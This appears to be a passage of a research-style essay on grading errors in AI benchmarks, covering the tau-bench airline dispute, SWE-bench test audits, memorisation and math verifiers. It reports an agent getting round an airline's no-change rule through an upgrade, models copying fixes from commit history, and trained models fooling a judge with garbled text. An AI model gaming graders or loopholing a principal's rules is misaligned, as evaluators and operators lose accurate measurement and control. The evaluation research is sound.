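In the disputed task, a distressed customer wants to move his flights by two days. He holds a basic-economy ticket, the policy says basic-economy flights cannot be modified, and the grader counts a refusal as correct. Opus 4.5 used another sentence in the policy, quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Its solution was to upgrade the ticket to a higher cabin and then change the flights, which the policy allows for tickets in that cabin, but the grader marked this as a failure.

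There is a good case that the grader was wrong. The policy permits each step, and the customer pays the difference for a ticket that can be changed. Anthropic wrote in its engineering post that the model "actually came up with a better solution for the user", and called the solution legitimate in its launch post. Yao and colleagues' illustration of the airline tasks in the original benchmark also offers some support. Their agent refuses to change a basic-economy ticket, then offers to cancel it and book a new one. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. They present this as the right response, so the ban on changes was evidently not meant to rule out every way of getting a different flight.

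According to the system card, however, the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. A ban on changes achieves little if any agent can get around it in two steps. The card adds that the model sometimes considered downgrading the ticket afterwards. The customer would then hold a basic-economy ticket with different flights, which the ban rules out, and the argument that he had paid for flexibility would be much weaker. The better result for the customer doesn't settle the matter either, because the agent was working for the airline. The launch post acknowledges that in other contexts such a path could count as reward hacking, or gaming a rule or objective in a way its author did not intend.

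Outside readers have not settled the question either. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the behaviour acceptable unless an explicit instruction forbids it. He also reports that Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 gave answers that favoured the airline when asked about the case.

Anthropic then tried a clearer policy, which said it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, not only direct ones. The model stopped using the loopholes. This is good evidence that the model had not been ignoring a rule it understood, but it can't show which reading of the original policy was correct, because the new wording defines a different task.

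What the original policy leaves open is whether a ticket's restrictions depend on the fare the customer first bought or on the cabin the ticket is in now. Either of these sentences would answer that:

- "Flights on a ticket bought as basic economy cannot be changed, even after an upgrade."
- "After an upgrade, the rules of the new cabin apply, including its rules on flight changes."

With the first sentence, an agent is correct to refuse and fails if it makes the upgrade. With the second, the database that results from the upgrade has to count as correct in the reference. The author also has to decide whether an agent that refuses still passes, since a policy can allow an option without requiring the agent to offer it. A builder who wants to test whether agents respect the purpose of a rule can leave the loophole in, but then the policy has to state that purpose.

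The scores show why this matters for comparisons. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks that dealt with the loopholes and with several other faults:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but 10.4 points apart on the corrected ones. The loopholes explain only some of this gap, and Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models. But the company also advised against using the airline section to compare models, and Sierra, which makes the benchmark, has since included several of Anthropic's corrections in the next version, *𝜏³-Bench*, along with many from an audit by Amazon.

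### Why disagreement did less harm in retrieval

Retrieval researchers met this problem early because relevance is a matter of opinion. Two people often disagree about whether an article is relevant to a topic, and critics argued that such judgments varied too much to support an evaluation.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested the objection on TREC collections. For each of 48 TREC-4 topics, two more assessors independently judged a sample of the original assessor's documents, up to 200 that the original assessor had judged relevant and 200 judged not relevant. Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. The overlap was around 0.4, which means that if two assessors each marked 100 documents relevant, only about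 57 documents would be marked relevant by both.

Voorhees then asked whether the choice of assessor changed the ranking of the systems. Choosing one of the three assessors' judgments for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible sets of judgments, any of which could have become the official one. She ranked the TREC-4 runs with a sample of these sets. NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings, so on average only about 3% of the pairs of runs changed order. A later summary of the study gives 0.890, or between 5% and 6% of pairs. The scores did change with the assessor, so in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* Voorhees treats only comparisons within a collection as meaningful.

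That summary comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), in which Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on a collection from 2019. Its 43 topics are search queries with no description of what the searcher wants, and assessors grade each passage from 0 to 3. Agreement was much worse, with an overlap of 0.15 on the four grades, yet tau was 0.897. Some systems still ranked lower under the new judgments. One that used GPT-4o to reorder BM25's results fell significantly.

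Some of the disagreement came from queries that could reasonably be read in more than one way. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wants to know what to expect. Another, who rejected nearly everything, imagined a reader who knows the medical terms and needs only the link between the two conditions.

Parry and colleagues also scored their annotators against the official judgments, as if the annotators were search systems. Even their averaged grades reached an nDCG@10 of only about 0.81, and the best current systems already score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would match the first assessor's opinions more closely than other people do, but it might not be better at search.

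In code and mathematics, experts can often settle a question by checking the answer directly. They can run a function to see what it returns, and a computer can check whether two formulas are equal or whether each step of a formal proof follows. If two experts disagree about such a question, at least one of them is wrong, so there is no need to average their opinions. But these checks work only once the task specifies what to check. Every field in the airline database is exact, but the disagreement is still about what a sentence in the policy means.

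Voorhees's result is therefore less reassuring for pass-or-fail benchmarks than for document retrieval. In retrieval, an assessor judges hundreds of documents per topic, so one unusual opinion changes a system's score only slightly. On a pass-or-fail task, one verdict determines the entire score, and it changes the total for a set of 50 tasks by two percentage points. Disputed verdicts also fall mostly on models that find unusual solutions, so they are less likely to cancel out between systems.

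### Two experts, one verdict

As a working rule, Anthropic's engineering post calls a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. It adds that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. To apply the rule strictly, a builder gives both experts the task text and an output, but not the reference or the grader's verdict, which might influence them.

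If the experts agree with each other but not with the grader, the grader or the reference is probably wrong. The research organisation METR found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost credit and did worse than models that ignored it. Two experts given only the task text would have passed an output that exactly reached the score. They would also pass working code that fails because a test requires a file path that isn't in the task text.

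If the experts disagree, changing only the grader won't help. The builder can rewrite the text, accept both outcomes or remove the task. The Princeton leaderboard removed tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the 26 airline tasks that remain. Removal is quick, but it may discard the tasks on which capable models differ most.

The result depends heavily on which outputs the experts see. Two experts shown only a plain refusal and a direct change to the basic-economy ticket would almost certainly have agreed, and the airline task would have looked sound. People disagree only about the upgrade. The outputs should therefore include the strangest ones available, and the experts need to look again when a new model does something that no earlier model did. Even then, their agreement doesn't prove that the task is sound, because two people from the same field can share an assumption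 that the text doesn't state. A program should also check the answer where possible.

Reviewing every task this way takes a lot of work, and Anthropic suggests starting with tasks that strong models fail on every one of many attempts, because these are more often broken than too hard. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, fits this pattern, since no task remained unsolved after its maintainers repaired 28 tasks, some of them misspecified. Starting there would have missed the airline task, though, because any model that refused the customer passed.

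## Writing tests for code that accept more than the reference patch

Nobody wrote the tests in SWE-bench to grade AI systems. They come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how that history becomes a set of tasks, in roughly these steps:

1. The benchmark's makers pick an issue, which is a user's bug report or request, that the project has since resolved.
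2. They find the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers discuss and then merge. Its code becomes the reference patch, and its tests become the hidden tests.
3. They run the tests with and without the reference patch, and sort them into those that only pass with it and those that pass both times.
4. They give the agent the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the change.

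Step 3 runs the tests on only one correct solution, so it doesn't filter out a test that would reject every other correct solution.

Such tests are common because programmers often write them while looking at the finished change, after a discussion that the agent never sees. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a scikit-learn user reports that a function ignores its `copy` option. The maintainers decided to retire the option and warn anyone who used it. The test therefore requires a warning with an exact text, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24, but the issue never mentions a warning. An agent that makes the option work has arguably done what the user wanted, but it fails. The test is reasonable for the project because it confirms the change that the maintainers agreed on.

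In the pyreverse task, pylint-4551, the unstated requirement is a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import. The issue's example class has an argument `a` with the type hint `str`, and the requested diagram shows something like `a : String`. A solution that draws this diagram still fails if it lacks that function, because the import error stops every test in the file.

The task sympy-18199 has a different fault, which is that its hidden tests cover issues the task doesn't describe. The task describes only a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p) by finding the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function leaves it out. The pull request resolved this issue and two others, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's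 runs, models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI calls the pyreverse test narrow because it accepts only one way of doing what the task asks. It calls the `nthroot_mod` tests wide because they check things the task doesn't ask for. A builder can repair a narrow test by loosening it, and wide tests by either dropping the extra tests or adding the missing requirements to the description.

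### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI first tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded a task if any of the three raised a serious objection. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed nearly impossible tasks.

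The pyreverse and `nthroot_mod` tasks both passed this screening. A likely reason is that a reviewer has to imagine the solutions a test would reject, and the reference patch makes its approach look natural.

The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The percentages in the table below are OpenAI's, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

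| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among those a strong model failed, not across the whole benchmark. Checking failed tasks is a good way to find bad tests because bad tests cause failures, but this also means the sample contains a higher share of them than the benchmark does. For this kind of reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies and benchmarks, reports every rate with the sample it came from and does not pool the rates.

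The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, since the audit left out 362 tasks. A task that o3 solves every time can still have a narrow test, if o3 happens to produce the expected name or has memorized it.

The 16.4% figure is a share of tasks, so it also doesn't give the rate of wrong rejection, f, which is a share of correct outputs. A narrow test might reject nearly all correct solutions or only a few unusual ones. If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score, 80.9%, would already be close to it. But models did pass some of them, more because of memory than skill.

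OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

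"Broken" has a broader meaning here than in the first audit because it includes tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers labeled this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%, or about 30. Without those tasks, the two totals are roughly 180 and 170. The reviews therefore agreed fairly well on how many tasks might reject correct work, and most of the difference between their totals came from weak tests. These figures are approximate because the engineers often gave a task several labels.

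So about 24% of the tasks had faults that could cause wrong rejections. Datacurve's estimate for the same benchmark was also 24%, but that is the share of correct implementations that the tests reject, so the match doesn't confirm either number. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so both totals omit any faults that the filter missed among the other 445.

Some faults leave an agent no fair way to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the task description specifies one space and the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

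### Models that remember the reference

A model can pass a narrow test without guessing if it saw the reference patch during training. In the Django task whose tests require the parameter `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 said that the parameter was in Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

To test whether other models had memorized similar material, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference patch and the tests, and a separate judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced patches or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to reproduce details of the description and the patch, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate the problem,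 so they show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how many.

When tests are narrow, this memory raises a model's score. Suppose two models each write correct code for 70 of 100 tasks, and the tests for ten of those 70 require a name that the description leaves out. The model that remembers the names scores 70, while the one that works out its own solutions may score 60. A developer who removes such a benchmark's solutions from the training data can therefore lower a model's score without making it worse at programming.

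The effect could be large. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Some of those passes may have come from good guesses, since a model that knows a project's conventions can sometimes predict a function's name. Comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the solutions and one without, would settle this, but OpenAI did not run that comparison.

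Copying the solution during the test has the same effect as remembering it. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had found the correct solution in the project's commit history, The Decoder reports.

A builder who wants to compare models fairly needs both looser tests and fresh, private tasks. With looser tests, models no longer gain from remembering the names used in the reference patch, but a model that remembers the whole fix still has an unfair advantage. Fresh, private tasks remove any advantage from memory, though their tests can be just as narrow if the builder doesn't loosen them too.

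### Tying each test to something the task states

The most direct remedy is to find, for each thing the tests check, the sentence in the task that requires it. If there is no such sentence, the builder either adds one or removes the check. Similarly, Gorinova and colleagues recommend that builders who keep a single reference patch declare which of its behaviours are required and which are incidental.

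La, Jo and colleagues (2026) applied this on a large scale in *GameEngineBench*. They created 110 tasks by removing features from nine existing game projects, describing what each feature should do, and asking agents to rebuild it. They linked 1,032 of their 1,114 hidden tests to particular requirements. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed at least one test, 819 had a failing test that could be traced to a named requirement. Anyone who thinks a rejection is unfair can look up the requirement and argue about that.

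Testing a program from the outside also helps. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark where agents keep extending their own code, the tests use only the public interface, such as the command line or a file format, so an agent can organise the code inside however it likes. A few checks read the source code, but they enforce rules stated in the instructions, such as which programming language to use.

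For pyreverse, a test of this kind would run the tool on the class from the issue and check the type next to `a` in the diagram. It would need to accept `str` as well as `String`, because the expected output in the issue is only "something like" `String`, and `str` is Python's own name for the type.

Hiding the reference patch from the test writer also keeps the patch's names out of the tests. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model writes tests from the issue and the unfixed code, and may not look for the official fix or the official tests. Its tests may not check private attributes, how often one function calls another, or the wording of error messages that the issue doesn't specify. At least one test must fail on the unfixed code. The drawback is that a test writer without the patch may misread the issue and write tests that even the reference patch fails.

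All of this depends on the task having a stable interface. A command-line tool has one, but a new function inside a library has no name until someone chooses it, and a test needs that name to call it. In such cases, the fair solution is to specify the name, the arguments and the expected return value in the task. The benchmark then no longer measures how well agents make some design decisions, but the narrow test already required specific choices that the task didn't state.

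### Property tests

A property test checks a condition that every correct output must satisfy, usually on many inputs, instead of comparing the output with a stored answer. The `nthroot_mod` task suits this well. For each prime p below 50 and a range of small values of a and n, a test could try every x from 0 to p − 1 and keep those for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When asked for all roots, the function should return exactly that list.

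For example, with p = 7, n = 2 and a = 2, the squares of 0 to 6 leave the remainders 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so the correct roots are 3 and 4. With a = 7, the only root is 0, which is the case in the bug report. Any correct method of finding the roots passes. Because the test uses only primes, it doesn't require the extension to other moduli that isn't in the description.

A test can miss the original bug if it checks the wrong property. The buggy code might pass a test that only checks whether each returned number is a root, because the reported problem is a missing root. Many tasks also have no property that is both easy to compute and strong enough to rule out wrong answers. For example, it is hard to define one for whether a diagram is readable. If checking the output requires a full second implementation, the builder may make mistakes in it.

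### Comparing several implementations

If another implementation exists, a test can run it and the submitted code on the same inputs and compare the results. *Multi-step SWE* does this with the standard version of the database program sqlite3. The comparison is fair because the task is to match sqlite3's behavior.

A reference patch is a less reliable standard, since much of what it does is incidental. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches from three coding agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. For each patch, they asked a language model to write a test on which it and the reference patch would behave differently, and they obtained such a test for 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't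 specify which behaviour was right.

In one of the undecided cases, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a certain kind of figure object. The reference patch and the agent's patch both stop the crash, but after the figure is loaded again, the reference patch keeps the figure's link to its drawing area available, while the agent's patch leaves it empty. The only requirement in the issue is that the crash stop. If a benchmark failed every patch that behaves differently from the reference, it would wrongly reject at least 4 of these 77 patches and possibly as many as 55. It is better to treat a difference as a reason to examine the patch more closely.

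Several implementations are more useful for checking the tests. If a test fails a solution known to be correct, either the test is too strict or the task description omits something the test requires. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automated this check while adding stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote variants of the reference patch, and three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the original. If a test rejected a variant they judged equivalent, a model rewrote the test to be less specific.

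After this step and an earlier one that looked for hard-coded messages, the researchers still found by hand that 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) had new tests that enforced details of the reference patch. The variants probably share too much with the patch they came from, just as several runs from one research group in a TREC pool can share a design decision that comparing them won't reveal. Solutions from different programmers or unrelated models would be a harder test, but someone would first have to establish that they are correct.

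### Wrong patches that pass

Loosening a test lowers the rate of wrong rejection but can raise the rate of wrong acceptance, g, which was already a problem in SWE-bench. In the task seaborn-3010, a function that fits curves has to handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and then raised an error if their lengths differed, so it failed whenever only x had missing values. The patch passed because the original test only covers the case where both inputs have missing values. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this bug by having a language model write more tests.

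They also found wrong patches that passed because of defects in SWE-bench's grader rather than in the tests. The grader reads test results from a log, and it misread some test names when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting this and similar defects exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passing.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely, even for this one benchmark:

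| Study | Passing patches | How the researchers looked for errors | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues in *SWE-ABS*, with the *UTBoost* tests | 11,041 | Extra tests written by a model | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | The same, plus inspection of patches that differ from the reference | 11.0% (estimate) |
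| Yu and colleagues in *SWE-ABS*, with their own tests | 11,041 | Extra tests aimed at deliberately broken patches | 19.8% |

The 7.8% is the most reliable of these figures. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. Benchmark builders could catch such patches with little extra effort by running the other test files too, leaving out tests of coding style. The 11.0% is an extrapolation from the 77 inspected patches, and it counts only those that were certainly wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

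The 19.8% figure needs more caution because 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches belong to the 53 tasks whose new tests at first enforced details of the reference patch, before the researchers repaired them. The rejections lowered the leading system's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth.

Their main example is also open to argument. One Django task is to change how a database password is passed on. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 passing patches do not, so they fail if someone has set the password as a number. The researchers count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and an engineer could reasonably disagree about whether the task includes handling them. The seaborn issue includes a request to handle missing data, so the extra test there is easier to defend.

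These shares are the fraction of passing patches that are wrong, whereas g is the fraction of wrong patches that pass. Calculating g also requires the number of failures. By the benchmark's count, the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied solved 58.5% of the 500 tasks on average and failed the other 41.5%. Wrong patches accounted for about 6.4 points of the 58.5%. If every patch that failed was wrong, g was 6.4/(6.4 + 41.5), or about 13%. Correcting the score would require both g and f.

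*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR's study with project maintainers, applied a stricter standard. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the acceptance rates by 68%. Even so, about half of the passing AI patches would not have been merged, and the adjusted scores were 24 points lower than the benchmark's.

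Some of the objections were to bugs or damage to other code, but many concerned style and project standards, which SWE-bench doesn't try to measure. So the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The human baseline also shows how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. The study is better evidence that a patch can pass the tests without being ready to merge than it is of how often tests accept wrong patches. A builder who wants the benchmark to cover code quality has to say so in the task and grade it separately, perhaps with a model judge that reads the patch.

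### Checking loosened tests with broken copies

A builder who has loosened a test needs to know whether it still catches mistakes. The usual method is to introduce one error into a correct solution, creating what programmers call a mutant, and run the tests on it. If the mutant passes, the tests have missed the error.

La and colleagues made 567 broken copies of their reference solutions, covering 72 of the 110 tasks, and their tests rejected 550 (97.0%). They call this an upper bound because they used the same copies to find and repair weak tests. Of the 17 copies that passed, 13 had errors in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault, three had errors in code no test ran, and one depended on a condition the tests could not reliably produce. In one case, a timer that should have kept sending new opponents into the game fired only once. The test checked that the timer was running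 at the start of the match, but not that a second wave arrived.

A test that accepts only the reference patch would reject every broken copy, so tests must also be checked against correct patches that differ from the reference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran tests written by coding agents on patches from 619 tasks, including both patches that had passed the official evaluation and patches that had failed it. The agent setup that was best at rejecting incorrect patches rejected 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Because the official tests determined which patches counted as correct, a novel correct solution that they rejected would be counted as incorrect, so the true figures may differ somewhat.

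Reducing one of the two errors doesn't always increase the other. In a networked game, a player's health has to be the same on the server and on every player's machine. A test could read the source code to see whether the programmer marked the health value for sharing, but code with the right mark may still fail to send the value. La and colleagues also start a full game session, damage a character on the server and wait for the new value to reach a connected player's separate copy of the game world. This test depends less on how the code is written and more on what it does. Of the 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 failed at least one full-session test. Without those tests, every system's score would have been 13 to 21 points higher and the ranking would have changed.

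La and colleagues looked for overly strict tests by inspecting failures from trial runs of eleven AI systems, and they loosened the tests that had rejected valid work. They then froze the tests and had every system solve every task again, so that no graded submission had influenced the tests. The choice of systems still mattered, because the inspection could reveal only the unfair tests that their solutions failed, much as the runs in a TREC pool determine which relevant documents assessors see. A later agent that works differently may fail overly strict tests that none of the eleven failed.

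As a final check, two game developers reviewed 195 graded submissions against the task descriptions and upheld every verdict. On the 30 submissions that both reviewed, they at first disagreed about three, because the description was ambiguous. If the 195 verdicts were independent, finding no errors would make an overall error rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But they come from only 39 tasks, with five systems' submissions for each, so a few of the other 71 tasks could still have unfair tests.

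## Comparing answers and reasoning with a reference

Most mathematics problems have a single final answer, so a grader needs no hidden tests. It only has to decide whether the model's answer and the reference mean the same thing. Researchers call a program that does this with hand-written rules a rule-based verifier. It works in roughly four steps:

1. It finds the final answer in the response, usually inside a `\boxed{}` command that the prompt asks for.
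2. It removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces.
3. It parses both answers, which means turning the text into mathematical expressions.
4. It checks whether the two expressions are equal, for example by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result.

Each step can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The program may miss an answer that the model wrote outside the box. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a popular verifier, can also fail on problems with several answers, and that parsing can even alter the reference. Commas can be ambiguous, since "1,234" can be one number or a list of two. Even if a program parses both expressions correctly, it may lack the context from the question needed to match them. In a geometry problem, 0.5π and 90° can be the same angle, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues point out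 in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025).

Question-answering benchmarks compare words instead. The program typically puts the text in lower case and removes punctuation and articles. It then either requires an exact match or measures the overlap, usually with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Gianluigi Buffon" and a model answers "The goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon", two of the four remaining words match. P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while an exact match gives zero. The answer is right, but it loses credit for being a sentence.

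### How often rules reject correct answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers were marked wrong when a small reasoning model answered each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times. A common rule-based program, Prime Verifier, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one. That check can't reveal correct answers that the two models overlooked, so the true number may be higher.

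In the paper's abstract, the 38% is given as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The rate f is a share of the correct ones. There were a million answers, four to each of 250,000 problems, and about 774,000 were outside the rejected group. If the program accepted all of these and all were correct, f was 87,000 wrongly rejected answers out of 861,000 correct ones, or about 10%. It was higher if many of the 774,000 had failed the format check or were wrong.

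The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came next, and then notation, as when the reference is an interval and the model writes an inequality. Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into 31 types, so a program would probably need many rules to catch them all.

Huang and colleagues estimated f directly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer by comparing it with the reference. Those labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples. For answers from the strongest model, three rule-based verifiers accepted an average of 86% of the correct ones, so f was 14%. It was as high as 22% on the more difficult problems. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct.

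The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules misjudge more often. A leaderboard that relies on such rules therefore understates the lead of the best models. The rules did much worse outside mathematics. Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers on a set of general science questions.

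The rules are reliable when they accept an answer but not when they reject one, so a natural remedy is to send only the rejected answers to a model judge. Huang and colleagues found that this combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, while over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. It also did better than a small model judge alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy cases.

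### When the verdict is also the training reward

These verifiers do more than grade benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and the verdict on each answer becomes its reward, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Both studies used a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each problem several times and the training program compares the rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / √(variance of the rewards + ε)

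Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely.

If two of eight answers to a problem are correct and the rewards are accurate, A_i is about 1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the others. If the verifier rejects one of the correct answers, that answer's A_i falls to about −0.4, so training discourages it. If the verifier rejects both, every reward and every A_i is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

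Xu and colleagues found that the second case was common early in training. On the hard problems they had selected, the verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the model judges found none for only 35%. The gap narrowed later on. They then fine-tuned a small model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that the rules reject, which added 6% to the cost of training. The table gives the results for one of the two models they trained, Qwen2.5-7B:

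| Benchmark | Grader | Trained with rules alone | Trained with rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | Model judge | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | Rules | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | Rules | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| AMC | Rules | 44.6% | 43.4% |

Almost all of the gain was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. They also picked training problems on which the rules had rejected correct answers, so the gain on an ordinary mixture would probably be smaller. However, the last three benchmarks used the same kind of rules for grading, so a model that had learned to solve more problems but wrote its answers in unusual forms would get little credit for the improvement.

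Huang and colleagues used a more ordinary training set and found that adding a model judge to the rules raised scores by an average of 2.3 points over six benchmarks. More training did not close the gap. The gain was 3.6 points on the general science questions, where the rules missed over half of the correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 model judges on 168 answers and trained models with both kinds of verifier. It also found that a strong model judge matters most when answers are hard to check.

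A model judge brings the opposite risk of accepting wrong answers, which training then rewards. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to recognise equivalent answers, it became more accurate on their fixed test set. But the model being trained learned to produce patterns that made this judge accept wrong answers, and most of the gain over using rules alone disappeared. The model's best average was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% using the judge without fine-tuning and 55.0% using rules alone. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text fooled every judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while judges that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a reward.

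### What a judge gains from a reference solution

Comparing final answers is enough when only the result matters. If the reasoning also matters, or if the output is code, a model judge has to read the whole solution, and the benchmark's builder has to decide whether to show the judge a reference.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* provides some of the best evidence for showing the grader a reference solution. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions, with and without the official solution. Marking error was the average distance between the model's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. With the solution, the error fell for all five models, for example from 0.131 to 0.083 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.120 to 0.065 for Claude Opus 4.5. Individual human markers had an error of 0.051, measured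 against the majority verdict of three.

A reference can also show what the question's author meant. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer being graded was about 4.2 million newtons, the force from the water alone. The official solution is 28 million newtons because it includes the atmosphere above the water. Without the official solution, all five models gave the lower figure full marks.

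Seeing the solution helped the models catch mistakes but did not make their marks more accurate on correct answers. On the 652 answers that the human markers considered fully correct, the error of the models' averaged marks was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. The overall figures imply that the error on the remaining answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

The cases in which all five models contradicted the human markers fit this pattern. When the models had the solution, the number of worthless answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, while the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The counts are small, and the researchers also told the judges with the solution to be strict, which may explain part of the increase. Judges could be too rigid without the solution as well. When a question asked how much longer a soccer field is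 than an American football field, all five models rejected 9.361 yards, although it rounds to the official answer of 9.4.

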